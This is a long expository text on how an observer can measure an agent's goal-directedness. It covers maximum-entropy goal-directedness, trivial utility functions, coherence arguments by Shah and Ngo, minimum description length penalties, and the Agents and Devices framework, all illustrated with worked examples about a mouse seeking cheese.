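When an observer doesn't know an agent's utility function, MEG takes the best score that any function in a chosen class achieves. The observer has to limit the class because some utility function always makes the agent a perfect optimiser, as two simple constructions show.

### Two trivial utility functions

A constant utility function gives every outcome the same value *c*. Since the probabilities of the outcomes sum to 1, the agent's expected utility is *c* whatever it does, so every policy is optimal.

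The history-matching function gives 1 to the history the observer recorded (the full sequence of situations and actions) and 0 to every other history. A policy's expected utility is the probability that it produces the recorded history. This probability is the product of the environment's probabilities for the recorded situations and the policy's probabilities for the recorded actions. The policy controls only the action probabilities, and their product is largest when each is 1. A perfect optimiser therefore repeats the record exactly, and any departure from it has a utility of 0.

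Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese in all but the fourth and seventh of ten trials. The constant function makes every move equally good, so it predicts each move no better than a coin flip. The history-matching function makes only the observed moves optimal, including the two wrong turns, so it predicts all ten with certainty and scores 10 bits better than a coin flip. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese and errs one time in five scores only 2.8 bits better than a coin flip.

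The advantage disappears at the eleventh trial. To predict the mouse's next move, the observer must decide what utility the function assigns to histories of eleven trials. If it assigns 1 to every history that starts with the recorded ten moves, then going towards the cheese and going away are equally good, and the prediction is 50% for each. The observer could instead assign 1 only to histories in which the mouse then goes towards the cheese, or only to those in which it goes away. Both versions fit the ten recorded moves perfectly, so the observer can't use the record to choose between them.

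From then on, "it wants cheese" gains an average of 0.28 bits per move over the coin and the history-matching function gains nothing, so their scores are equal after about 26 more trials. An observer who refits the history-matching function after every trial can keep its score higher forever, but the function will never have predicted a move in advance.

According to *Goal-directedness*, an observer can also construct a reward function that makes only the observed behaviour optimal when some randomness is involved. This is true if the randomness is in the environment, because the function can reward the observed action in each situation, but not if the agent itself randomises. The 80% mouse's expected utility is a weighted average of what it would get by always going towards the cheese and by always going away. This average can't be higher than both, so the mouse is optimal only if they tie,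 in which case always going towards the cheese and always going away are optimal too.

A noisy planner removes this obstacle. If the utility of each action in each situation is the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 predicts exactly those probabilities, since exp(ln *p*) = *p*. The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, so these actions get utilities of ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61. A utility function that copies the policy in this way exists for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

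### Shah's and Ngo's arguments

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a construction of this kind against an argument about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that agents with inconsistent preferences harm themselves in avoidable ways, so a sufficiently optimised agent should look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. Arguments of this type rest on results such as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states for preferences between lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. The theorem has four conditions:

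- the agent can compare any two lotteries;
- its preferences never go round in a cycle;
- they don't reverse abruptly when probabilities change slightly;
- mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the agent prefers.

If all four axioms hold, the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique up to rescaling and shifting. Shah objects that a utility function exists for any behaviour, including behaviour nobody would call goal-directed, such as always choosing an action whose name starts with the letter A. We therefore can't infer that an agent has a goal from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

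Richard Ngo developed the objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) by asking what an outcome is. A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Suppose that outcomes are states of the world at one moment, that the traveller could have stayed put each time, and that $50 is worth *c* to them, where *c* is positive. The three payments imply

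*U*(San Jose) − *U*(San Francisco) ≥ *c*,
*U*(Berkeley) − *U*(San Jose) ≥ *c*,
*U*(San Francisco) − *U*(Berkeley) ≥ *c*.

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 3*c*, so no utility function fits. But if outcomes are entire histories, the traveller may like round trips. Then no set of choices is inconsistent, and Ngo points out that no theorem requires utility to depend on states instead of histories.

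Defining utility only over states would also exclude some reasonable goals. Ngo gives the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether the writer succeeded, because records can be lost or falsified. Shah suggests a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

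Even when utility is defined over states, the contradiction depends on the observer ignoring details. The traveller comes back to San Francisco older and with new memories. If this counts as a new state, San Francisco′, the three conditions require only that *U*(San Francisco′) − *U*(San Francisco) ≥ 3*c*, which is possible. Similarly, we would normally call someone inconsistent if they refused an ice cream and accepted one a second later, but only because we treat the two offers as the same. Ngo concludes that consistency is meaningful only after an observer has sorted outcomes by the features people care about, and prefers to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. Ngo later added a note doubting that the definitions based on states and histories were useful, but stood by the broad argument.

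The economists' test for consistent purchases relies on the same kind of sorting. The shopper who bought mostly bread one week and mostly cheese the next failed it because the observer assumed that a basket was worth the same in both weeks. If utility can depend on the week, the two purchases no longer contradict each other, and no shopper's weekly purchases can fail the test.

*Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* reports that the replies to Shah disputed his conclusions or his reading of the original argument, but not his criticism of utility functions as a definition of goals. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the argument as technically sound but thinks it misses a connection. The review takes this connection to be whether maximising utility is the best or simplest explanation of a system. A utility function that contains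 all of the system's behaviour is probably no simpler than a mechanical description. This is close to Dennett's requirement that talk of goals should improve on the alternatives. Shah, too, expected an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function would have to be fairly simple.

Other proposals narrow the set of functions differently. Hoagy's *When do utility functions constrain?* considers only classes of functions for which the agent's available actions systematically change its expected utility. This excludes the constant function, but apparently not the history-matching one, since a single wrong move reduces the agent's expected utility to zero. Ngo later suggested defining goals in terms of the agent's own concepts, whether these refer to outcomes, rules or its own thoughts. Those concepts are hard to find, but the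 review cites some encouraging work by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who wrote candidate goals in a language for planning tasks. Their method inferred goals better than a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, and its inferences resembled people's.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker link between consistency and goals. In Levine's example of how such a force could work, an agent that pays to trade its way round a cycle ends up poorer, so competition may favour agents that look like maximisers. This may explain which agents survive, but it doesn't help an observer decide whether a particular record of behaviour is evidence of a goal.

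### Rogers's four-part conjecture

Following a suggestion from Adam Shimi, Rogers conjectured in *Goal-directedness* that an observer can fit any behaviour as closely as they like by complicating any one of four components of an explanation, including the goal, and keeping the others as simple as possible. For example, complicating any of the four could explain the mouse's two wrong turns.

| Component | Why the mouse went away on trials four and seven | Status of the conjecture |
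|---|---|---|
| Goal | It wanted to avoid cheese on those trials | Proved |
| World model | It believed that the way to the cheese led away from it on those trials | Open |
| Limits on knowledge | Its nose pointed to the wrong side on those trials | Open |
| Limits on reasoning | It worked out the better move but picked the worse one on those trials | More or less proved |

Rogers credits Shah with proving the part about goals. He says the part about reasoning is more or less demonstrated by Stuart Armstrong's argument, which fits the behaviour by adjusting the planner. Rogers also expects the four explanations to be about equally complex. This is plausible in the mouse example, because each explanation contains the same list of exceptions, "trials four and seven".

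The two open parts are not yet precise enough to prove. A proof about world models would have to specify which false beliefs the observer may attribute to the agent. If any belief is allowed, the observer can explain any action by saying the agent thought it would achieve the goal.

The part about knowledge seems to need an extra condition. Suppose the mouse can also stay where it is, which never gets it any cheese. A mouse that wants cheese, understands the maze and reasons perfectly will never stay put, even if it is wrong about where the cheese is, because it will believe that moving to the more likely side gives it at least an even chance. Limits on knowledge can therefore explain an action only if some belief about the current situation would make that action best.

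Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model and a goal, so an observer can't recover both without further assumptions. But an observer who knows the goal can learn a great deal about the model from behaviour. In Levine's example, an agent that wants to cure a patient chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment works, and an experimenter sets the probability that it favours the second. Suppose the agent switches to the second treatment when this probability passes 0.6, and each treatment is useless when the variable favours the other. At the switching point the agent considers the two equally good, so 0.4 times the cure rate it expects from the first treatment when favoured equals 0.6 times the rate it expects from the second when favoured. The agent must therefore believe that the first rate is 1.5 times the second.

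Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt turned this method into a theorem. For almost all decision problems of a certain kind, if an agent chooses optimally under every local change to its environment, its choices reveal an exact causal model of whatever affects its utility. If its choices are only nearly optimal, the model is approximate. But the theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal and that the agent is good at achieving it. An observer who uses false beliefs to explain the agent's failures can't rely on the second assumption.

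### Restricting what utility may depend on

One remedy is to limit the variables a utility function can use. MacDermott and colleagues let the observer choose target variables that exclude the agent's actions. If utility could depend on both the situation and the action, a function could give 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Any deterministic policy would then be the only optimal one and get the highest possible score. The mouse would score 1 bit whether it always went to the cheese, always fled or always turned left. MacDermott and colleagues say that, for the same reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very insightful.

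Scores can also rise for random policies. The mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right, scores 0.278 bits for wanting cheese. If utility may depend on the side and the move, a function close to the policy-copying one raises the score to almost 0.51 bits, which is all anyone could predict about the mouse's moves.

Excluding actions doesn't always exclude the trivial functions, because you can sometimes work out what an agent did from the situations it passed through. Suppose a mouse lives on a ring of three squares, and on each move it can stay, go clockwise or go anticlockwise. It goes clockwise three times, landing on each square once. A mouse that moves at random is equally likely to be on any of the squares after each move. If every square has a fixed value, both mice have the same expected utility whatever those values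 are, so the circling mouse's MEG is zero. But if a square's value can change from one move to the next, a function can reward being on the right square at the right time. Circling is then the only optimal policy, and its MEG is the maximum, log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits.

Neither choice is satisfactory. If the values are fixed, the measure fails to detect the goal of a mouse that wants to patrol its territory, but if they can change, every fixed route gets the maximum score, which effectively brings back the history-matching function.

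### Which cheese?

The observer also has to decide how finely to divide the outcomes. Suppose a mouse can see four holes, which contain cheddar, brie, bread and nothing, and always picks the cheddar. If the target variable is whether it gets cheese, half of the choices are optimal and the mouse scores 1 bit. If the target is which food it gets, only one choice is optimal and the mouse scores 2 bits. A second mouse that picks cheddar and brie equally often scores 1 bit either way, so only the finer variable distinguishes the two mice.

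A variable's high score isn't enough reason for the observer to choose it. Any function of the coarse variable is also a function of the fine one, so dividing outcomes more finely can never lower the best score. Choosing variables by score alone would push the observer towards ever finer ones, and eventually back to a function that describes the agent's exact history.

The score also depends on how the observer divides up the actions. If the observer lists two actions, approaching the cheese and moving away from it, a perfect mouse, which always approaches, scores 1 bit. If the observer splits moving away into walking away and running away, the same mouse scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

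Rajcic and Søgaard ask what goal we mean when we say that a mouse wants cheese. It might want this particular piece or any piece, to eat it now or to claim it for later, or only to relieve its hunger. It might even find cheese by looking for something yellow, without being aware of anything more. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The general problem is to distinguish a goal defined by a list of conditions from a goal with one more condition. They think that this is very hard without precise definitions and that such definitions would be impractical outside toy examples.

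An experiment can often settle one of these questions. To find out whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, the observer can swap in another piece and see whether the mouse still goes to it. But if every trial used the same kind of yellow cheddar, "it wants cheese", "it wants cheddar" and "it wants something yellow" all get the same score. No finite set of experiments can rule out every extra condition.

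The choice of variables can also hide a goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may be misleadingly low if the agent is pursuing something the observer didn't think to measure. An agent with a low score may therefore still have goals for which the observer lacks evidence.

### Testing on new behaviour

Another remedy is to fit the utility function to part of the agent's recorded behaviour and test how well it predicts the rest. This is a standard defence against overfitting, where a model fits chance features of its data and so predicts new data badly. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot programmed to find anything that looks blue and shoot it with a laser. Someone could keep the idea that the robot wants to minimise blue by adding exceptions, such as one for holograms. The essay compares this to overfitting a curve.

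The observer fits each utility function and its planner to the mouse's first ten trials, holds both fixed, and then scores their predictions for ten new trials. The history-matching function predicts an even split on every new trial, so it gains nothing over chance. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese and errs one time in five gains an average of 2.8 bits over the ten new trials if the mouse behaves that way.

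Ten trials are a weak test, though. The cheese hypothesis scores worse than the coin whenever the mouse goes towards the cheese fewer than seven times, which happens about 12% of the time even when the hypothesis is exactly right. If the mouse moves at random, the cheese hypothesis still scores better than the coin about 17% of the time.

The observer must also not use the new trials to choose the utility function. Ten moves towards or away from the cheese can form 1,024 different sequences, and for each sequence some utility function predicts it with certainty. An observer who tries all of these functions on the new trials will find one that gets every move right, whatever the mouse does. That function has then been fitted to the new trials, so the observer would need further trials to test it.

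Even a careful test can't reject every trivial function. It rejects functions that record only the order of past moves, but the policy-copying function records how the agent responds to each situation. If the same situations recur and the agent's habits don't change, this function predicts new moves as well as any other hypothesis could. It then passes the test, although the only desire it attributes to the mouse is to do what the mouse usually does. New trials of the same kind also can't separate goals that fit the old trials equally well, such as wanting cheddar and wanting something yellow.

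A third remedy is to penalise utility functions for complexity, which MacDermott and colleagues mention as an alternative to restricting the variables. Rogers notes that a reward function built to match a history is as complex as the behaviour itself, so it would be heavily penalised.

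## Charging for complexity

The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, sets the size of the complexity penalty by counting the bits needed to send a record of the agent's behaviour, including the explanation used to shorten the record.

### The two-part code

Suppose Alice and Bob both know which side the cheese was on in every trial, but only Alice saw which way the mouse went. To tell Bob, she first sends a hypothesis *H*, which consists of a utility function *U*, a planner and any false beliefs that *H* attributes to the mouse. She then sends the moves, in a code that uses fewer bits for moves that *H* makes likely. The length of this two-part code is

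L(*U*) + L(planner) + L(beliefs) − Σ log₂ P(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*, *H*),

where L is a description length in bits, *aᵢ* is the mouse's move on trial *i* and *sᵢ* is the situation it faced. The first three terms add up to L(*H*), the charge for complexity. The last term is the log score with its sign reversed, which statisticians call the log loss. Alice chooses the hypothesis with the smallest total. Some published definitions of goal-directedness use a charge of this kind.

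Choosing the smallest total is the same as choosing the most probable hypothesis, given a particular prior. Bob has to know where the hypothesis ends and the moves begin, so no hypothesis's codeword can be the start of another's. The sum of 2^(−L(*H*)) over all hypotheses is then at most 1, by Kraft's inequality, so an observer can use 2^(−L(*H*)) as the prior probability of *H*, scaling up if the sum is below 1. Each extra bit of description therefore halves the prior probability. By Bayes's rule, the probability of *H* after seeing the data *D* is proportional to 2^(−L(*H*)) · P(*D* | *H*). Taking −log₂ of this product gives L(*H*) − log₂ P(*D* | *H*), which is the total length of the two-part code.

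An observer can use this prior without believing that most agents have simple goals. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald describes preferring simple hypotheses as a strategy for small samples, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. If the agent's real goal is complicated, an observer using this strategy starts with a crude approximation and chooses more complicated ones as data accumulate.

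### The mouse over *n* moves

Random choice predicts each move with probability ½, so encoding the moves takes *n* bits. Its own description is short enough to ignore. The history-matching function makes no errors, so Alice only has to describe the function itself. Listing its moves takes *n* bits, and saying what to do with the list takes a constant *c* more. The total is *n* + *c* bits, which is always more than random choice needs.

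Suppose the cheese goal and the Boltzmann formula take 20 bits to describe. Once the observer has fitted β, the moves take an average of 0.722 bits each, but Alice also has to tell Bob the value of β. There are *n* + 1 possible counts of moves towards the cheese, so she could send the count in log₂(*n* + 1) bits. Grünwald explains that this is more precise than necessary. A record of *n* moves only determines a probability to within about 1/√*n*, so there are about √*n* values worth distinguishing. Specifying one of them takes ½ log₂ *n* bits, which brings the total to about 20 + ½ log₂ *n* + 0.722*n* bits.

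| Moves | Random choice | History-matching | Wants cheese, fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 + *c* | 28.9 |
| 84 | 84 | 84 + *c* | 83.8 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 + *c* | 168.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 + *c* | 746.9 |

For a typical mouse, the cheese hypothesis first beats random choice at 84 moves. By 200 moves it is ahead by 32 bits, or odds of almost four billion to one. At 84 moves, the saving has a standard deviation of about 7 bits, so luck could easily make the crossing about 25 moves earlier or later. For a less reliable mouse that goes to the cheese 60% of the time, the hypothesis needs 857 moves to beat random choice.

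The charge of ½ log₂ n bits for β is an approximation. *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022) gives the exact charge for a coin of unknown bias after ten flips as 2.22 bits, whereas the approximation gives ½ log₂ 10, or 1.66 bits. At 84 moves the difference is about 0.4 bits, enough to delay the crossing by one move.

Alice can also avoid sending β. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, note that the precision with which an observer writes down such numbers affects the trade-off, and they instead use a prequential code, which predicts each item from the ones before it. For the mouse, Alice and Bob could agree to predict "towards" with probability (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 2) after *k* moves towards the cheese out of *m*. A record in which eight of ten moves are towards the cheese then takes 8.95 bits, compared with 7.22 if they had known the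 best-fitting probability from the start. The extra 1.73 bits are needed because they have to learn that probability from the moves. Yang and colleagues measured this excess for neural networks that classify pictures, and found a correlation above 0.9 between it and the networks' errors on new pictures. That is some evidence that the excess measures a kind of complexity that matters for prediction, although they also say that researchers dispute whether simplicity arguments apply to large networks.

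The history-matching function's list of moves can be compressed. If 200 of 1,000 moves went away from the cheese, Alice could send the number of wrong turns and then say which of the possible arrangements occurred, which takes 727 bits. Explaining that the list is about cheese and how to use it takes another 20 bits, so the total is 747 bits, the same as for the cheese hypothesis. In general, a hypothesis that contains the shortest possible description of the record needs at most a constant number of bits more than the best two-part code. The observer therefore can't tell from the total alone whether a regularity belongs to the agent's goal or only helps to compress a list. The two hypotheses differ in how their bits are divided, since the cheese hypothesis has about 25 bits of explanation and 722 bits of unexplained error, whereas all 747 bits of the history-matching function are explanation.

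### The exchange rate between fit and simplicity

Each bit of explanation and each bit of log loss adds one bit to Alice's message, so the two can be added directly. No other score has a built-in rate for converting it to bits, and nothing in the mouse's behaviour favours one rate over another. Measured by squared error, for example, the cheese hypothesis beats a coin flip by 0.09 per move. If one unit of squared error counts as one bit, the hypothesis needs 223 moves to offset 20 bits of explanation. If one unit counts as ten bits, it needs only 23 moves.

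An observer can derive a rate for converting squared error into bits by assuming how the errors are distributed. Suppose the hypothesis predicts the mouse's position in a corridor, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ squares. The log loss is then a constant plus 0.72/σ² bits for each unit of squared error. This rate is 0.72 bits if σ is 1 and 0.08 if σ is 3, so choosing a rate means assuming how erratic the mouse is.

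Grünwald argues that log loss is the only reasonable choice for the second part of the code. Any other set of code lengths for the moves would match the probabilities of some rival hypothesis. If that rival were true, the observer could keep choosing the wrong hypothesis no matter how many moves they saw.

Even with the log loss, the one-for-one rate depends on the code. A code that repeats every bit of the hypothesis is wasteful but valid. It doubles the complexity penalty for the cheese goal to 40 bits, which moves the crossing from 84 moves to 157.

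### Comparing whole curves

Rogers suggests a way to put off choosing a rate. The observer plots every explanation of a given type by its complexity and accuracy, and traces the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. If the agent is pursuing a goal, a small increase in the goal's complexity should bring a large gain in accuracy, so the curve for goals should rise steeply. The observer then compares this curve with the one for explanations that don't mention goals.

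*Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses a similar curve, which gives the length of the shortest two-part code as a function of a limit on the model's complexity. For the record of 1,000 moves, the total is 1,000 bits until the limit reaches about 25 bits, which is enough to allow the cheese hypothesis. The total then drops to 747 bits and stays there as the limit rises to the complexity of the history-matching function. An observer who picks the simplest explanation at which the curve levels off will choose the cheese hypothesis, even though the history-matching function has the same total.

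To compare goals with habits, suppose a mouse lives in a maze with 100 junctions, each offering two exits. At every junction it takes the exit on the shortest route to the cheese with probability 0.8, and it visits all the junctions equally often. A list of habits takes one bit for each junction it includes and predicts nothing at the others. The cheese goal takes 20 bits and covers the whole maze. The average log losses per move are as follows, ignoring the bits for the noise setting, which both descriptions need.

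| Bits allowed | List of habits | Cheese goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.972 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.944 | 0.722 |
| 50 | 0.861 | 0.722 |
| 100 | 0.722 | 0.722 |

The goal does much better than the list of habits over most of the range, and the observer can see this without knowing what a bit of complexity is worth. But the curves cross, because below 20 bits a partial list of habits is better than nothing. When curves cross, the observer needs a rate or some other way to weigh one part of the curve against another. Rogers also leaves open how to combine equally good explanations into a single score.

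### What the charge decides as the data grow

The complexity penalty for a hypothesis stays the same as the record grows, apart from the small addition for fitted numbers, while the total log loss increases with every move. A hypothesis that predicts better therefore ends up with the lower total eventually, even if it is much longer. For the mouse that flips a coin when it isn't hungry, a hypothesis that takes hunger into account has a log loss of 0.4 bits per move, compared with 0.722 for one that ignores hunger. If it is 40 bits longer, it has the lower total after 125 moves, and if it is 1,000 bits longer, after about 3,100.

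According to Grünwald, for a wide variety of models, any fixed code for hypotheses will eventually lead the observer to the true one, provided the true hypothesis has a finite length in that code. The observer has to fix the code before seeing the record. Otherwise, they could design a code that represents the whole record by the single digit 1, and the history-matching function would receive almost no penalty for complexity.

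With enough data, the complexity penalty only decides between hypotheses that predict equally well. "It wants cheese" and "it wants cheese until 1 January 2040, and bread after that" make the same predictions until that date. If the second is 15 bits longer, the odds against it are 32,768 to 1, whether the observer has seen ten moves or a million before then. If the planner is also unknown, even hypotheses with opposite goals can predict equally well.

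### Dependence on the language

The length of a description depends on the language. The usual reply is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that, for every object *x*,

|K_A(*x*) − K_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*,

where K_A and K_B are the object's Kolmogorov complexities in the two languages. The proof is short. Someone can write an interpreter for B in language A. Putting the interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program, so a description in A is never longer than the one in B by more than the interpreter's length. The same works in the other direction.

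The constant doesn't grow with the object, so it hardly matters for an enormous record, but it may matter a great deal for a mouse's short one. If a change of language adds 40 bits to the cheese goal, the crossing shifts from 84 moves to 230. With a 10,000-bit interpreter, a change of language could push it to about 36,000 moves. As Grünwald says, we learn little about small samples from the theorem.

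A change of language can also reverse which of two explanations is simpler. Rogers gives an example with two rules for turning one number into another, where a rule's complexity is the number of basic operations it takes. The first language can multiply by 8 or by 3 in one operation, so "multiply by 8" takes one operation and "multiply by 9" takes two, because it multiplies by 3 twice. The second language can multiply by 3 or by 2 in one operation, so "multiply by 8" takes three operations, while "multiply by 9" still takes two.

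Which of two goals is shorter to state can also depend on the language. "It wants cheese" is shorter than "it wants cheddar" in a language that has a word for cheese but can only describe cheddar as a kind of cheese. If the language instead has a word for each variety and none for cheese in general, "it wants cheddar" is shorter, because "cheese" has to be written as a long list of varieties. If every trial used cheddar, the two goals fit equally well, so the choice between them depends only on the language.

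Rissanen's later work removes some of this arbitrariness by charging for what a whole class of hypotheses can fit. The charge is

log₂ Σ P(*D* | the hypothesis in the class that fits *D* best),

where the sum runs over every record *D* that could have occurred. Grünwald interprets it as the logarithm of the number of hypotheses in the class that the data could tell apart. For example, suppose the class contains every utility function of the cheese's side and the mouse's move, joined to a Boltzmann planner. Over 84 moves, half with the cheese on each side, the charge is about 6.3 bits, whatever language the observer uses. But it is a charge for the class, so it gives no reason to prefer one member to another. The observer also still has to choose the class.

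*K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* objects to measuring complexity by the single shortest program. Many different programs can sort a list, for instance, and the essay counts all of them by adding up 2^(−length) over the programs and taking −log₂ of the sum. A goal with eight programs of 20 bits each would then have a complexity of 17 bits. This seems a fairer way to penalize a goal that people can express in many ways, but each program's length still depends on the language.

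### Complexity that no program can compute

Even in a fixed language, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. That longer program might be only a few thousand bits long, but by definition no program of a million bits or fewer can print that string.

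An observer can put an upper bound on a utility function's complexity by finding any program that outputs it, because the complexity is no greater than that program's length. A shorter program may still exist, so comparing goals by these bounds is risky. If the shortest known program for one goal is 50 bits long and the shortest known for another is 60, the second goal may still be simpler.

Grünwald's practical alternative is to use a less expressive language, in which a computer can always find the shortest description. An observer might allow only goals of the form "reach an object with these features", with the features drawn from a fixed list. If there were 2²⁰ possible goals (about a million) and all their codes were the same length, each code would be 20 bits long. But some patterns can't be described at all in such a language, so a mouse that visited the squares of its cage in the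 order of the digits of π would look random.

### Charging for computing time

A description can be short and still be useless for prediction. The equations of particle physics are short, and in principle they cover everything a mouse does. But to apply them, an observer would need the state of every particle in the mouse, which would take far more bits to record than any list of its moves. Even with that state, calculating the mouse's first step would take longer than the mouse would live.

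In chess, the hypothesis that a player wants to win and plays perfectly is very short, because its planner only has to try every continuation to the end of the game. But no computer could finish that search. A planner that looks two moves ahead and counts pieces takes more bits to describe, but it chooses a move almost at once.

Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of a program:

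length in bits + log₂(number of steps).

The logarithm comes from the time needed to search for a program. Searching through programs in order of length means considering about 2^ℓ of them to reach one of length ℓ. If each runs for *t* steps, the search takes about 2^ℓ · *t* steps, and the logarithm of that is ℓ + log₂ *t*. A planner that examines every sequence of ten moves in four directions goes through about a million sequences, so its running time adds at least 20 bits, as much as the cheese goal itself.

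Levin's charge is too small for an observer who needs predictions in time to use them. A simulation of 10⁴⁰ steps would take today's fastest computers far longer than the age of the universe, but the charge for its running time is only 133 bits. If the simulation predicted every move correctly, it would save 0.722 bits per move compared with the cheese hypothesis and recover those 133 bits in fewer than 200 moves. The observer can deal with this more directly by setting a deadline and rejecting any explanation that can't produce a prediction before the agent acts. The observer could also charge a fixed amount per second, but would have to choose that amount without any help from the data.

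Both a time limit and a penalty for computation make the score depend on the observer's computer. The Martians in Nozick's objection, who can predict people particle by particle, would incur little penalty for using physics and might never need to mention goals. An observer could instead use the agent's own limits and rule out explanations that need more memory or time than the agent has. That makes sense if the explanation is supposed to describe how the agent works, but if it only has to predict what a mouse does, there is no reason to reject a planner just because the mouse couldn't run it.

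Rogers left out computing time at first, expecting the difference in difficulty between goals and algorithms to be fairly uniform. The chess example makes this doubtful, because two planners with the same goal can take very different amounts of time.

### Which components to charge for

An observer has to penalize the complexity of every component they can adjust to fit the agent. If the planner carried no penalty, the observer could choose one that ignores the utility function and outputs the recorded moves, and every agent would appear to have a simple goal. The same problem would arise if the observer could attribute false beliefs to the agent without a penalty.

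A component that is the same in every explanation can be left out of the complexity measure, since counting it would add the same amount to every total. Rogers treats the observer's own model of the world this way, and measures the complexity of each later layer assuming the earlier layers are already available.

For the wasp in the sugar trap, suppose that "it wants to be in the trap" and "it wants sugar" each take 20 bits to describe, and that the belief that it will escape nine times in ten takes another 10. If the observer has seen only the flight into the trap, the trap goal gives the shorter message. But suppose the observer has also seen the wasp repeatedly choose a flower over a bare leaf. With nectar worth 2, a leaf worth 0 and β = 1, the sugar goal predicts each of these choices with probability 0.88, while the trap goal predicts an even split. The sugar goal therefore saves 0.82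 bits per choice, so after 13 choices it gives the shorter message, even with the 10 bits for the mistaken belief.

Leaving the world model out of the bit count is harder to justify when the observer compares goals with other kinds of explanation, which may not need one. In the maze with 100 junctions, the cheese goal predicts the mouse's turns only if the planner has a map, and recording which junction each of the 200 exits leads to takes about 1,330 bits. A list of habits needs no map and takes 100 bits, so it is by far the shorter explanation if the observer counts the map. But if the cheese moves, each new location requires another 100-bit list, while the same map and goal work for all of them. Once the mouse has found its way to cheese in 14 different places, the goal is the shorter explanation even with the map included.

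## Definitions that combine fit and simplicity

At least four published proposals combine fit with a penalty for complexity, and they differ mainly in what they compare a goal with. Two hypothetical mice help show the differences. The reflex mouse lives in the usual two-sided box and steps towards the smell of cheese without planning. The table mouse lives in a maze with 1,000 junctions, each with two exits. Someone chose an exit for every junction by flipping a coin, and the mouse always follows the resulting table, which takes about 1,000 bits to write down. Most people would probably call the table mouse aimless but be unsure about the reflex mouse.

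### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's contrast between mechanical and goal-based explanation into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or to probabilities of outputs. An agent optimises a utility function in some environment. The observer gives each device *d* a weight *w_d* and each utility function *u* a weight *w_u*, with each set of weights adding up to 1, and averages the probabilities they gave to the recorded actions:

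M_devices = Σ *w_d* · P(actions | inputs, *d*)

M_agents = Σ *w_u* · P(actions | inputs, *u*).

Both classes start with a probability of ½, so by Bayes's rule

P(agent | record) = M_agents / (M_agents + M_devices).

If the agents' log loss is ten bits lower than the devices', the odds are about a thousand to one that the system is an agent.

The planner is epsilon-greedy, except that ε counts only the wrong moves. Orseau and colleagues don't fit ε to the record. They average over all values from 0 to 1, which has a simple closed form. When there are two actions and *u* makes *k* of the *T* recorded moves best, the record's probability is

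1 / ((*T* + 1) · C(*T*, *k*)),

where C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* moves out of *T*. For eight moves out of ten towards the cheese, this is 1/495, or 8.95 bits, the same as with the prequential code. Averaging avoids the upward bias of a fitted noise setting. But ε can be above a half, so a mouse that avoids the cheese eight times in ten gets the same score for wanting it.

Suppose the reflex mouse has gone towards the cheese in four of five trials on each side, and cheese is the only goal on the observer's list. The probability of this record is 1/495 under the agents. If a device has one unknown probability of going left when the smell is on the left and another when it is on the right, the record's probability under the devices is 1/30 × 1/30 = 1/900. The mouse is therefore an agent with probability 0.65, which rises to 0.84 after 100 trials in the same proportions.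 The agents score higher because they have one unknown number and the devices have two, so the result is no evidence that the mouse plans anything. If the observer describes the device's outputs as "towards the smell" and "away from it", the devices also need only one number, and the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at a half however long the record is.

The same applies to the thermostat. Orseau and colleagues point out that the device description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature near the target". A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. Their third example is the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. Without search, the network only reacts to the board, but describing it as a device takes a huge list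 of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

### The grid-world results

In the experiments, a triangle moves in four directions through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters chose its moves. The four possible goals, one for each balloon, have equal weights, and the agents know the layout. A device reacts only to its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which gives 24 contexts. Each context has its own unknown probabilities for the four moves. The table gives the log loss of each class, converted to bits.

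| What the triangle did | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Followed the walls | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
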